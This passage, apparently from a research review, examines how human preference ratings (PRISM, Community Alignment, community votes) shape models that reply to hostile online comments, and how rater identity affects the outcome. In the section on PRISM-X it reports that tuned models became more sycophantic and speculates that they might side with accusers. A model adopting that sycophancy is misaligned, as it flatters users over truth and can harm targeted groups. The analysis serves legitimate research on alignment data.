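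Abrasive answers may also appear mostly in conversations where every answer scores poorly. A user who asks an inflammatory question might get three refusals, scored at 20, and one blunt reply, scored at 35. The blunt reply wins even though its score is low for the dataset. Kirk and colleagues found that refusals lowered scores. The analysis by Kyrychenko and colleagues accounts for differences between conversations, which should remove some of this effect but perhaps not all.

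Participants continued the conversation with the model they rated highest, so Kirk and colleagues can't rule out that some picked an offensive one because it was more fun to talk to.

Nobody has tested which explanation is right, and the toxicity estimate is rough. Its 95% interval for top-rated answers runs from 0.26 to 1.20, and the effect was unclear outside controversial conversations. Openly abusive answers were rare. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged only 162 of the 68,371 answers in PRISM, so the estimate must come mainly from differences between mild answers.

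The discrepancy matters for DPO because DPO discards the scores and keeps only which answer won. In the example with ten people, the result then depends on how the developer builds the pairs:

- **Best against each of the others.** The abrasive answer's four admirers contribute three pairs each, and its six critics contribute only one pair each that includes it. It therefore wins 12 of its 18 pairs. By the pooling formula for divided raters, with β at 0.1 and a reference model that finds all four answers equally likely, training favours it over each bland answer by about 1,000 to 1.
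- **Best against worst.** Each person contributes one pair. The abrasive answer wins four and loses six, and training favours each bland answer over it by about 58 to 1.

The ratings are the same in both cases. A developer could choose the first method only because it yields more training data, and end up with a model that six people in ten dislike. Kyrychenko and colleagues also suspect that tuning on pairs misses important details in what people think of the answers.

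### Whose preferences these are

Kyrychenko and colleagues found that people whose own messages were more toxic gave toxic answers higher scores than others did. This difference (0.244) is smaller than the overall penalty for toxic answers (0.659), so even these users may not have liked toxic answers on balance. But a model that adapts to each user would learn to be ruder to rude people, and the researchers warn that this could create a feedback loop.

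Participants who thought it important for an AI to reflect their values or cultural perspective rewarded reasoning less (by 0.294) and curiosity more (by 0.220) than those who didn't. People under 45 penalised toxicity and personal stories more heavily than older people. White participants rewarded reasoning more than others did, by 0.305. Nearly two thirds of the participants were white, so the average preference for reasoning partly reflects who took part. How much people rewarded compassion, affinity and respect varied less between groups, and none of those differences passed the researchers' threshold.

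All these raters were judging a chatbot's answers to their own messages, which is very different from a quarrel. Someone who asks a chatbot about immigration wants an answer, and a question in return delays it, but in a comment thread the same question may be the first sign that anyone is listening. The difference is even clearer with personal stories. The crowd workers who judged comments from *The Globe and Mail* counted such stories as a good trait, whereas PRISM participants marked them down, perhaps because a chatbot has no personal experiences to recount.

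The rater's position in the conversation differs as well. Under PRISM's method, the hostile commenter in the town-hall thread would score the replies, and those scores would be used for training. The members of the faith being argued about would have no say, and neither would the neighbours who read without commenting.

PRISM contains something like hostile messages, and the more toxic ones drew answers that were more toxic but also more compassionate. The 2023 models had some tendency towards reply (a) when a user was angry, even before anyone tuned them for it.

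### What the same people say they want

Before talking to any model, each PRISM participant wrote a few sentences about how an AI should behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) read all 1,500 answers and coded the values in them. 49% of participants asked for truthfulness, and no other value reached 25%. Helpfulness and friendliness, coded together, came to 23%, politeness to 22%, and protection from harm to 21%.

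Even people who wanted truthful answers disagreed about what that meant. Some wanted expert consensus with sources, and some wanted every side presented so they could decide for themselves. Others wanted facts that are unpopular or that they felt "political correctness" suppresses. Someone who wants sources might ask where reply (b) gets its facts, while someone who wants every side might object that it gives only one.

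Reply (b) also has the trait that participants rejected most. About 18% said that an AI should not be biased or try to influence people's opinions, and counterspeech is an attempt to influence opinion. Many of them wanted to make up their own minds. But they were thinking of an assistant, and might feel differently about a bot that answers an attack on their neighbours.

Participants were openly divided on two other points that affect a mediator:

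| Trait | Mentioned it | Of those, wanted it | Of those, rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like manner | 15% | 57% | 33% |
| Guardrails on content | 11% | 65% | 23% |

Supporters of a human-like bot asked for warmth and empathy, though some knew it would be an act. One participant thought "a false compassion would go a long way". Opponents wanted the bot to keep its distance, and a few found a friendly machine creepy. A reply such as (a), posted by a bot, would please the supporters and irritate the opponents.

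Preference pairs can't express many of these wishes, because participants attached conditions to them. They wrote, for example, that an AI should never be abusive unless someone asks for it, or should behave differently with children. Men were about 13 percentage points less likely than others to ask for helpfulness or friendliness, and people with postgraduate degrees were 11 points less likely to ask for politeness. The researchers call these comparisons exploratory. The coding is also subjective, since agreement between two human coders reached a kappa of only 0.49. People writing without preparation may leave out qualities they take for granted.

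People don't always reward what they ask for. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the conversations and found 12 with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases the participant had picked the answer with the most mistakes. One participant asked about the safety of Covid vaccines and dismissed the correct answers as propaganda. Preference tuning won't remove false claims that raters can't recognise or don't want to.

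### What a model learns from PRISM

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing these ratings directly in *PRISM-X*, for which they brought back 530 of the participants after two years. 92% agreed that what they had written in 2023 still reflected their preferences. The researchers had used DPO to tune one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on everyone's pooled ratings, and another copy with a version of DPO that also learns a short code for each participant. The participants talked to both tuned models, the untuned model and a fourth model whose prompt included a description of the participant, without knowing which was which.

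Compared with the untuned model, the pooled model scored 4.3 points higher on the 100-point scale and the personalised model 5.8 points higher. So tuning worked by the standards of the people whose ratings were used for it, and personalising the model added only about 1.5 points.

Part of the gain came from length. The tuned models' first answers were longer, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose an answer by 1.57. Once Kirk and colleagues allowed for length, the pooled model's advantage shrank considerably. A model judge also rated the style of the answers on scales from 1 to 10. The tuned models were more specific (by 0.46), more sycophantic (0.50) and more inclined to act as a friend (0.63), and slightly less willing to take a position (0.11). Participants gave higher ratings to answers with the first three traits.

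These shifts are small, but mostly in the wrong direction for hostile exchanges. A sycophantic model agrees too readily with the person it is talking to, and in the town-hall thread that person is accusing a minority. Training on PRISM would probably push a model towards a version of (a) that sympathises with the accusation itself, though nobody has tested this.

In the same study, Kirk and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could stand in for the raters. They gave it each participant's profile and the transcripts of that person's four conversations, then asked it to rank the conversations as the participant would. Across all participants, its rankings closely matched people's, though it swapped the order of the two tuned models. It identified an individual's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own scores and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of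 the time. A model judge may therefore be good enough to find the most popular reply but poor at identifying who disagrees.

### Answers that nobody was offered

Raters can choose only from the replies they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that when those replies are too alike, a model can't learn how people's preferences differ. They found this even with PRISM, which they call the most diverse open-source preference dataset available before their own. In their example, a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model produces only secular answers, the ratings can't reveal that difference.

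Researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers written to express different values. These values varied along two scales, one from traditional and religious to secular, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. People in every country were spread widely across both scales. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers fell at the secular and self-expressive end, in a range that covered only 41% of the people surveyed.

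Asking a model for several answers adds little variety in values if it writes each one independently. Only 15% of sets of four contained an answer with traditional values, and 30% contained one that put security first. When the researchers instead asked for all four at once, with the instruction to "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because having one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely.

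They also tested the effect on training by taking the opening messages from PRISM and having a model judge always pick the answer that better fitted one value, such as tradition. This simulated a group of raters with perfectly consistent preferences. With PRISM's original answers, DPO still produced a model that expressed the value hardly more often than the untuned one. With the more varied answers, the fine-tuned models won about 70–90% of comparisons. The same judge picked the training answers and scored the results, so its mistakes affect both, but the contrast between the two sets of answers remains.

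This may help explain why personalisation added so little in *PRISM-X*. If the answers differed mainly in length and manner, the ratings would have contained little information about deeper differences between people. The same problem can arise when collecting ratings on hostile threads. If a polite model offers only versions of (a), members of the targeted faith have to pick the one they dislike least, and the data will show them choosing sympathetic questions.

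Zhang and colleagues used their method to build Community Alignment, a dataset they released publicly. The table compares it with PRISM and HH, the early Anthropic dataset.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per rater | Unknown | 6 | 26 |
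| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The raters came from the same five countries as the survey, and the languages are English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Because ten or more people rated the same prompt, a developer can see how much they disagree about identical answers, which PRISM rarely allows. Raters also explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons, so a developer can learn whether someone cared about tone or evidence.

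Community Alignment is still a dataset of chatbot conversations, and its value scales don't measure civility. India is the only Asian country it covers, and it covers none in Africa or the Middle East. The researchers balanced a subset of 2,215 raters by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by religion, the issue that divides people in the town-hall thread. For calming a thread like that, the dataset's method is more useful than its contents. A developer could ask a model for four replies that take different approaches to the same hostile comment and recruit raters from both sides of the dispute.

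### Effects on people outside the target group

Choosing raters from one group can harm others even when the ratings are only used to pick between existing models. Kirk and colleagues simulated this with PRISM's American participants. They repeatedly drew a panel of 100 people, selected the model that panel rated highest on average, and checked how the rest of the sample had rated it. When the panel was all men, the other participants tended to do worse than under a representative panel. When it was all white, the result was slightly better for the sample as a whole but worse for participants who weren't white. No winning model was the favourite of more than 45% of the people who saw it.

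Training for one group's benefit can also change how a model treats groups that aren't in the data. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, used DPO to reduce gender bias in three small open models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Their training pairs came from BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. One question describes parents choosing between a male and a female preschool teacher and asks who is the bad teacher. The correct answer to the ambiguous version is "Not answerable", because the text gives no evidence about either teacher, while the other version supplies that evidence.

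After training on gender questions alone, all three models answered more questions correctly for every attribute tested, including age, race, religion and disability. The average gains ranged from 3.7 points for Qwen to 14.5 for Mistral. However, all three models got worse on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, and Llama also got worse on those about sexual orientation and disability. In these categories, the models guessed more often when a question lacked evidence, even though they had become better at using evidence when it was given.

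Because the researchers trained only on gender, the experiment doesn't show whether the decline came from that topic or from training on any questions in this format. Some of Mistral's gain came from learning to answer with a single letter, as instructed. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the wrong guesses followed a stereotype or went against it.

Hostile comments are often ambiguous in the same way, because they accuse people without giving evidence. A forum that tuned a model to treat one religious minority fairly would also need to test it on attacks against disabled or gay people. It would need to score the ambiguous cases separately too, since the overall averages in this experiment rose for every group.

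## Rating experiments across countries, languages and identities

In PRISM, almost every participant rated different answers, so two people's scores can differ because of their tastes or because they read different things. Rating experiments avoid this problem by showing the same comments to people of different nationalities, races or beliefs.

The experiment closest to the town-hall thread is in *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online*, by Farhana Shahid and colleagues. About 600 people in India and the United States read English-language Reddit threads containing hostile comments about Muslims or gay people, with separate threads for each country.

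### Logical and dialectical argument

The first half of the study tested a prediction from cross-cultural psychology. In that field, a logical argument takes a position and supports it with evidence, on the assumption that one side is right. A dialectical argument assumes that each side has a point and looks for a middle position. In the town-hall thread, the two might read:

- Logical: "The congregation asked to rent a hall on Friday evenings. Nobody else has to do anything differently, so it's false that they expect the town to change."
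- Dialectical: "A town that changes fast can be unsettling, and these families need somewhere to meet. Perhaps both sides could talk about how the hall is used."

Reply (b), the rebuttal, combines a logical argument with a reproach. Reply (a), the sympathetic question, is closer in tone to the dialectical comment, though it addresses only the commenter's side.

Earlier studies found that Americans and Europeans tend to prefer logical arguments, while people in countries such as India and China prefer dialectical ones. In the study that Shahid and colleagues used as a benchmark, Americans chose the dialectical argument about 40% of the time.

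For the new test, GPT-4 wrote comments of both kinds for each thread. Participants saw pairs with one comment of each kind and picked the more constructive comment. GPT-4 then did the same task.

| Judge | Chose the dialectical comment |
|---|---|
| American participants | 73% |
| Indian participants | 65% |
| All participants | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 84% |

Both nationalities preferred dialectical comments, and the Americans did so slightly more often, contrary to the prediction. With about 200 choices from each country, the 8-point gap between the countries could be due to chance. The 16-point gap between people and GPT-4 is much less likely to be due to chance, and GPT-4 also differed significantly from each country's participants.

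GPT-4 chose the dialectical comment 1.24 times as often as the participants did. The paper describes GPT-4 as 2.46 times more likely to choose it, but that figure is a ratio of odds, which were 5.3 to 1 for GPT-4 and 2.1 to 1 for the participants.

Participants and GPT-4 also gave different reasons for their choices. Of the reasons participants ticked, 23% were about offering solutions, 21% about logic and facts, and 18% each about balance and politeness. GPT-4's most common reasons were balance (25%) and politeness (24%). A developer who uses GPT-4 as a judge should therefore expect it to undervalue the fact in reply (b) and to mark down the reproach.

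The difference between the participants' votes and GPT-4's may matter less after training than it seems to. If all the votes concerned one pair of replies, DPO with β at 0.1 would favour the dialectical comment by about 1,900 to 1 on the participants' votes and 16 million to 1 on GPT-4's, so a model trained on either set would almost never write the logical one. The choice of judge matters more for pairs where most people prefer the logical comment and GPT-4 doesn't, because it reverses which comment training favours.

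#### How far the result reaches

The two styles were hard to tell apart. Before the experiment, crowd workers labelled 123 of GPT-4's comments, and the majority recognised the intended style in only 71. Shahid and colleagues replaced the failures until they had enough comments on which at least 60% of the workers agreed.

The styles also differed in content. Both comments in a pair were supposed to take the same side, but in an example from India they hardly do. Both were written to be critical of Islam. The logical comment says that Islamic society must reform and get rid of its bigotry, while the dialectical one calls many Indian Muslims "as native as us" and asks people to oppose extremism, not Muslims. Someone who picked the second may have preferred its opinion rather than its style.

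The raters were crowd workers who could take part in English, and the study did not measure how individualist or collectivist they were. Of the Indian participants in this phase, 60% held a negative view of Islam, compared with 31% of the Americans. Shahid and colleagues did not analyse the results by religion, so the results do not show how Muslims judged the replies to attacks on Muslims.

These results don't overturn the older research, which mostly examined face-to-face conflict and long essays. The comments here were 70 or 80 words long, which may be too short to show a difference in reasoning style. Other research on online conflict is mixed too. One study that Shahid and colleagues cite found more trolling by Americans than by Indians, and another found that Taiwanese people reacted more aggressively to provocation than Dutch people did. Still, a developer who built a dialectical model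 for India and a logical one for the United States would be relying on a theory that failed in the setting where the models would be used.

### Writing with GPT-4

In the second half of the study, 103 new participants each wrote two comments. Some worked alone, and others wrote a draft and had GPT-4 rewrite it. Another 157 people then compared these comments with each other and with the ones GPT-4 had written by itself.

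| Comparison | Share who chose the first | Odds | Published odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's comment against a person's | 74% | 2.9 to 1 | 8.51 |
| Co-written comment against a person's | 64% | 1.8 to 1 | 3.19 |

According to the paper, the last column shows that people were 8.51 and 3.19 times more likely to choose the comments GPT-4 had worked on. But the calculation counts every pair twice, once for the winner and once for the loser, which squares the odds. People in both countries did prefer these comments, but by considerably less than the published figures suggest.

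The human comments compared with GPT-4's also came from crowd workers, who earned $1.70 for the whole task and wrote shorter comments than GPT-4 did. People with a stake in the argument might write better comments, or at least different ones.

Rewriting lengthened the average draft from 49 words to 73 and lowered its Perspective toxicity score from 0.18 to 0.08. Participants accepted 62% of the suggestions, often because GPT-4 had put their point more clearly. Some participants complained that it had changed what they meant. One Indian participant wanted gay people to have protection but opposed same-sex marriage, and GPT-4 wrote in favour of legalising it. Another described Muslims as "hardcore" and wanted to end a legal exemption that allows Muslim men several wives. GPT-4 changed the insult to "deep-seated religious commitment" and proposed writing the exemption into law.

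In the second case, the rewrite is more civil partly because it no longer expresses the writer's opinion. A faithful version would still have been unwelcome to Muslim readers, however politely GPT-4 phrased it. Perspective scores can't distinguish the two kinds of improvement because they don't compare the rewrite's meaning with the draft's.

### Dialect and the rater's beliefs

Toxicity researchers have examined raters' identities more closely than constructiveness researchers have. Much of the toxicity research concerns African American English, a variety of English spoken by many, but not all, Black Americans and by some other people. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in this dialect, a score of 95%.

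Classifiers learn such errors from human labels. When the researchers trained one on a widely used collection of labelled tweets, it marked 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in the English more typical of white Americans.

They then tried to change the labels. Crowd workers, three quarters of them white, judged whether tweets could offend anyone. Those who saw only the text said yes to 42.5% of the tweets in African American English. Others were also told each tweet's dialect and instructed to treat it as a clue to the writer's race, and they said yes to 33.1%. The researchers acknowledge that some workers in the second group may have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced.

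A later study by some of the same researchers casts doubt on a seemingly simpler remedy, recruiting more Black raters. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts. Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English. They differed a little on posts expressing prejudice against Black people, which Black participants rated 3.85 out of 5 on average and white participants 3.59.

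Beliefs made a bigger difference. The researchers measured racist beliefs with a questionnaire about resentment of minorities and denial of racial inequality. Participants with higher scores found the anti-Black posts much less offensive (correlation −0.51). The link was weaker in a second study, which had 571 posts and fewer raters per post. If enough members of a panel hold such beliefs, it can therefore match the population by race and still excuse anti-Black posts.

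#### Disagreement that averages hide

Two groups of raters can give the same average score and still object to different things. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) examines ratings of comments about people of colour on a scale from strong counterspeech to calls for genocide. White raters averaged 0.07 and other raters 0.03, which is practically the same given that scores typically varied by about 2.3. But the kinds of wording that were associated with high scores differed between the two groups.

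Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, explain how this can happen. If women find one comment toxic and men find another toxic, the two groups look alike when the ratings of both comments are pooled. They devised a measure that first detects splits within each comment's ratings and applied it to four datasets. Race and gender helped explain the splits in all four, and groups that were further apart, such as very religious and non-religious raters, disagreed more.

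In the two datasets with only five or six raters per comment, some splits did not match any possible grouping of those raters. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos suspect that the panel lacked the people who would have explained these splits. They estimate that reliably attributing a split to a group takes up to 20 raters per comment, far more than most projects pay for.

One dataset that does have enough is DICES, which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe in *DICES Dataset*. It contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. For one part, 104 American raters and a safety expert at Google each judged all 350 conversations. The expert disagreed with the majority of the raters on 34% of the conversations, and in nearly all of these the expert called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe.

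For hostile exchanges, the lesson is mainly about how to collect ratings. If five people rate (a) against (b) and split three to two, the developer can't tell whether the two in the minority share a faith or political outlook, or were just in a bad mood. With twenty raters whose backgrounds and beliefs are recorded, the developer would have a much better idea.

### Labels in other languages

When labelled text in other languages is scarce, developers often translate labelled English examples. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, report that recent guard models, language models that screen text for harm, rely substantially on such translations. They tested five freely available systems, including two current guard models, in eleven languages. The tests contrasted hateful sentences with harmless ones that looked similar, such as a slur used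 as an insult and the same slur used with pride.

The standard was the accuracy of a single native speaker. The systems fell short of it in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages, but in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters they remained close to guessing. (Two of the three researchers work for a company in the online-safety business, though they did not test any commercial product.)

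Sabadin and colleagues found that the language a system handles worst can seem the best treated if a developer counts only false alarms. A system that recognises almost nothing in a language as hateful will rarely flag harmless posts, but it will also miss most attacks.

Translated labels can fail in several ways. Translators can only work from sentences that somebody wrote in English, so the data leaves out hostility that depends on local history. In *ParsHate* (2026), a collection of Persian tweets, annotators marked the shortest piece of text that carried the hostility, which could be a cultural or historical reference instead of an abusive word. Islam has its own category because it is the main religious target of hate in Persian. An English example from a country where Muslims are a small minority may teach a model little about Iran, where Islam is the state religion and a similar sentence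 could be aimed at the government.

Tone can also change in translation. To put (a) into German, a translator has to choose between a formal and a familiar word for "you", and the familiar one could sound friendly in one forum and condescending in another. The English label can't be used to predict how the German will sound, because the English raters judged a text without this distinction.

Using native speakers as raters solves only part of the problem, especially when there are few of them. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments in context, used three student raters each for Spanish, German, Turkish and Arabic. One of the three Turkish raters reported extensive experience as a target of toxic language, and the other two reported none. If a developer took a majority vote, those two could always outvote the first.

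Raters can also share a language with the people arguing and still not understand the dispute. When Kambhatla and colleagues tested more receptive replies on American raters, they left out a Reddit forum about Brexit because the raters knew too little about the people and issues involved.

Some newer datasets at least record who the raters were. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), the Indonesian dataset IndoToxic2024 lists raters' religion, ethnicity, disability and presidential vote, among other things. CREHate has raters from Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States judge hate speech in English, which separates the effect of country from that of language.

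These resources concern hate and toxicity. Even if a system recognised every attack in Turkish, Turkish raters would still need to judge whether (a) or (b) is the more constructive reply to an attack.

### Does civility burden the people under attack?

If a member of the congregation wants to answer the commenter, a rule that rewards (a) over (b) requires the member to sympathise with someone who has just accused the member's own community. The commenter needed no such patience to make the accusation. The main objection to civility standards is that they apply to everyone but demand more of the targets of hostility.

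Shahid and colleagues cite the communication researchers Carstens and Friess, who argue that AI tools for online discussion rely on too simple an idea of civility. In their view, these tools favour highly educated people, who have had more practice in the approved way of arguing, and don't account for differences in language and culture.

One case from the writing experiment shows how this burden can work. A Muslim participant answering an Islamophobic thread accepted GPT-4's "neutral" version because their own views might be "too biased to meet the appropriate criteria", though nobody had told them so. This is a single case, but it counts in the experiment's figures as an accepted suggestion, and so as a success for the tool.

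Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, cite a 2024 study by Cinoo Lee and colleagues, which found that algorithms and users both disproportionately flag posts in which people describe their own experiences of racism. Seeing this happen lowered Black users' sense of belonging. Raters' values matter too. In the 2021 study of raters' attitudes, people with more traditional values found ordinary swearing more offensive (a correlation of 0.25), even when it wasn't aimed at anyone. Such raters would probably judge a target's angry but harmless reply more harshly.

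#### The case for a shared minimum

Defenders of civility standards reply that the people who suffer most from abuse gain most from rules against it. Abuse does affect some groups more than others. *Online racism, online mental health engagement, depression, and suicide risk* reports that racist content disproportionately affects Asian American and Black young adults, and that those exposed to it report depressive symptoms and thoughts of suicide.

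Chen and Lee's own results also support the reply. They analysed 501,540 judgments by 16,221 Americans of comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and compared how often different groups wanted the same comment removed. After adjusting for age, education and politics, women wanted removal 33% of the time and men 30%. The figure was 39% for Asian raters, 35% for Black raters and 33% for Hispanic raters, all higher than for white raters. Lesbian, gay and bisexual raters wanted removal 33% of the time and other raters 31%. The gaps are modest, but groups that often face abuse generally wanted more moderation.

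A single standard may still protect them unequally. Chen and Lee simulated teams of 20 moderators drawn from these raters and calculated how much of the toxicity each group perceived would disappear. With a team that matched the American population, perceived toxicity fell by 26.6% for Hispanic users. It fell least for Black users of any racial group, and their reduction stayed between 10.6% and 13.5% for every realistic team the researchers tried. LGB users fared worse than others until LGB moderators made up about 40% of the team. When five moderators voted on each comment, that threshold rose to about 70%.

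The simulation leaves out appeals, written rules and the other features of a real platform, but it suggests why a representative panel may not be enough. Black raters wanted more comments removed than white raters did, yet other moderators often did not remove the comments that Black raters found most toxic.

#### What this means for (a) and (b)

The objection and the response to it are partly about different standards. A minimum standard forbids threats, slurs and insults. Reply (c) breaks it by calling the locals idiots, while (a) and (b) both meet it. The objection is strongest against a higher standard that also requires warmth or balance and so ranks (a) above (b). Chen and Lee's raters were deciding which comments to remove. Their answers support a minimum standard, but they don't show that women or minorities want firm replies to attacks marked down.

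The evidence from Shahid and colleagues on the higher standard is mixed. People gave logic and facts as a reason more often than politeness, which supports (b), but they also chose the dialectical comment in two cases out of three. None of these experiments asked members of a targeted group to choose between replies like (a) and (b), and most existing data can't show which they would choose. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) notes that hate speech datasets rarely record whether the rater belongs to the group under attack.

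One exception is HS-Brexit, a dataset of 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration described in *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025). Three Muslims or immigrants in the UK and three researchers with a Western background judged every tweet. A developer could use the same design, with more people in each group, to compare how the groups judge pairs of replies.

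In preference tuning, marking (c) as rejected teaches the model the minimum standard, while marking (b) as rejected teaches it the higher one. The developer needs a reason to impose that higher standard on the people the comment attacks. Even the minimum standard depends on who applies it. If a Black member of the congregation wrote (b) in African American English, a careless rater or a classifier like Perspective might group it with (c).

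The burden also depends on who posts the reply. Offering sympathy or a rebuttal is less of a burden for a neighbour than for a member of the faith. *Commentary for Special Issue on Advancing Health Equity Among Black Communities* reports on research by Hurd and colleagues in which white students who saw racist posts about Black students were more willing to object when they knew the posts did harm, had guidance on what to write and thought that other people objected too. A model could supply the guidance by drafting (b) for bystanders, but only if its training had not taught it to avoid such replies.

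## What online communities accept, as a source of preferences

Recruiting enough raters from every side of a quarrel is expensive, and most forums have no budget for it. But their members already judge comments by voting them up or down and by answering some and ignoring others, and moderators remove what breaks the rules. Several researchers have tried to train models on these votes, replies and removals so that each community supplies its own standard.

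### From votes to preference pairs

Most of this work uses Reddit, where users can upvote or downvote every comment. Vote totals alone are misleading because earlier comments are visible for longer and so collect more votes. Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of Reddit votes, corrects for this by counting a comment as preferred to another under the same post only if it appeared later and still got more upvotes. *COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) used the same rule to collect about 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits (Reddit's separate forums). It also required the preferred comment to have at least twice as many upvotes as the other.

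Like raters' marks, votes don't record whether someone admired how a reply argues or simply agreed with it.

### Density in place of votes

Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, do without votes on pairs. They assume that the replies a community keeps accepting resemble each other, so a new reply that resembles many of them probably suits the community. Their method, DGRO for short, has four steps:

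1. A standard text encoder turns each accepted reply, and the message it answered, into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
2. For a new message, software finds the past messages with the closest embeddings (150 of them in the main tests) and collects the replies they received.
3. It scores each candidate reply by how closely these accepted replies crowd around it.
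4. The candidate with the higher score becomes the chosen reply in a preference pair, and the other becomes the rejected one. DPO then trains on the pairs as usual.

The score in the third step is a kernel density estimate:

density(y) = average over the accepted replies yⱼ of exp( −d(y, yⱼ)² / 2σ² )

Here d is the distance between two embeddings. An accepted reply identical to the candidate contributes 1 to the average, and a distant one contributes almost nothing. The bandwidth σ controls how quickly the contribution fades with distance.

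A toy version gives each reply one number, from 0 for the gentlest to 10 for the harshest. Suppose the newspaper's site has five accepted replies to comments like the one about the town hall, scored 1, 2, 5, 5 and 6, and σ is 1. An accepted reply then contributes 0.61 if it is one point from the candidate, 0.14 if it is two points away, and 0.01 if it is three points away.

| Candidate | Position | Density |
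|---|---|---|
| (a) question | 1 | 0.32 |
| A reply that gives the fact, then asks the question | 3 | 0.20 |
| (b) rebuttal | 5 | 0.52 |
| (c) insult | 9 | 0.002 |

DGRO would mark (b) as chosen when paired with any of the others. The mixed reply, which both sides might have accepted, scores below (a) and (b) because nobody on the site has written anything like it. Density measures how ordinary a reply is in a community, so it can undervalue a good new reply.

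#### Does density match the votes?

Gerard and Volkova first tested the method on Stanford Human Preferences, where they could check its choices. They name five subreddits for this test but report results for seven, and those results omit two of the five, on legal advice and simple explanations. The table shows how often each method picked the reply that had won the vote. Guessing would score 50%. The global version compares a candidate with replies to all kinds of messages, not just replies to similar messages. The supervised model learned from the votes.

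| Subreddit | Global density | Local density | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/askhistorians | 60% | 72% | 74% |
| r/askhr | 68% | 71% | 75% |
| r/asksciencefiction | 49% | 65% | 72% |
| r/asksocialscience | 59% | 64% | 80% |
| r/changemyview | 57% | 61% | 68% |
| r/askbaking | 53% | 60% | 65% |
| r/askculinary | 51% | 57% | 72% |

Local density beat global density in all seven communities, which supports the idea that a community's standard depends on what people are answering. It needed little data, reaching 95% of its best accuracy with 50 to 1,450 pairs. But r/changemyview, the only community devoted to arguing, ranked fifth, with density picking the losing reply 39% of the time. Collecting more data would not average out these errors, because they probably follow a pattern: density always scores more typical replies higher.

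The accepted replies in this test included both winners and losers of the vote, so the result shows that typical replies tend to beat unusual ones. This is a weaker finding than that density recovers what a community approves of. Accuracy also rose with the winner's lead in upvotes (a correlation of 0.48 across all the subreddits). The method works best where members already agree, so it is less suited to quarrels.

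Gerard and Volkova then used density to label the pairs for DPO on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model from 2023. The tuned model recovered much of the accuracy of one trained on the real votes, and four other base models came within 0.6 points of it.

#### Eating-disorder support and a war

The method is meant for communities that have no preference data. Gerard and Volkova chose eating-disorder support groups on Reddit, Twitter and specialised forums, where asking members to rate replies could distress them. They also chose Russian-language groups on the social network VKontakte that document an ongoing conflict. They measured acceptance by upvotes and deep comment threads on Reddit, replies and retweets on Twitter, replies and continued threads on the forums, and likes and reposts on VKontakte.

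Three model judges compared DGRO's replies with replies from a general instruction-tuned model, the same kind of model with community examples in its prompt, and a model trained on community text with SFT.

| Community | DGRO beat the general model | DGRO beat prompting with examples | DGRO beat SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 75.4% | 65.8% | 53.8% |
| Eating disorders, forums | 72.2% | 64.1% | 57.6% |
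| Eating disorders, Twitter | 76.1% | 66.3% | 56.9% |
| Conflict, VKontakte | 80.7% | 59.9% | 55.3% |

(For the first SFT comparison, the paper's text gives 58.8%.) Most of the advantage over the general model seems to come from learning the community's language, which SFT also does. Density adds a few points. DGRO was compared only with versions of a small, old model, so the results don't show whether it would beat a current chatbot with a careful prompt.

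The model judges scored replies on relevance to the message and authenticity, meaning whether they sounded like the community. Three experts per community rated 200 examples by the same criteria, and the models matched the experts' majority 78% of the time. Nobody scored whether the replies were constructive or what they led to. In an eating-disorder group, for example, a reply can sound authentic and still encourage someone to starve.

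Gerard and Volkova also report a case where the method failed. In a discussion about whether pharmacy-made versions of the weight-loss drug semaglutide are safe, it ranked a generated reply that defined the keto diet above one that asked a confused question about the drug shortage. Both were far from anything the community had accepted, so the ranking was arbitrary, but it still produced a training pair.

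### Telling the model which community it is in

DGRO needs a separate model for each community, whereas ComPO, Kumar and colleagues' method, trains one model for many. The researchers put the subreddit's name in front of the post during both SFT and DPO, much as Ramesh and colleagues did with group names. The name matters because a liberal and a conservative subreddit, for example, can vote in opposite ways on the same two answers about immigration.

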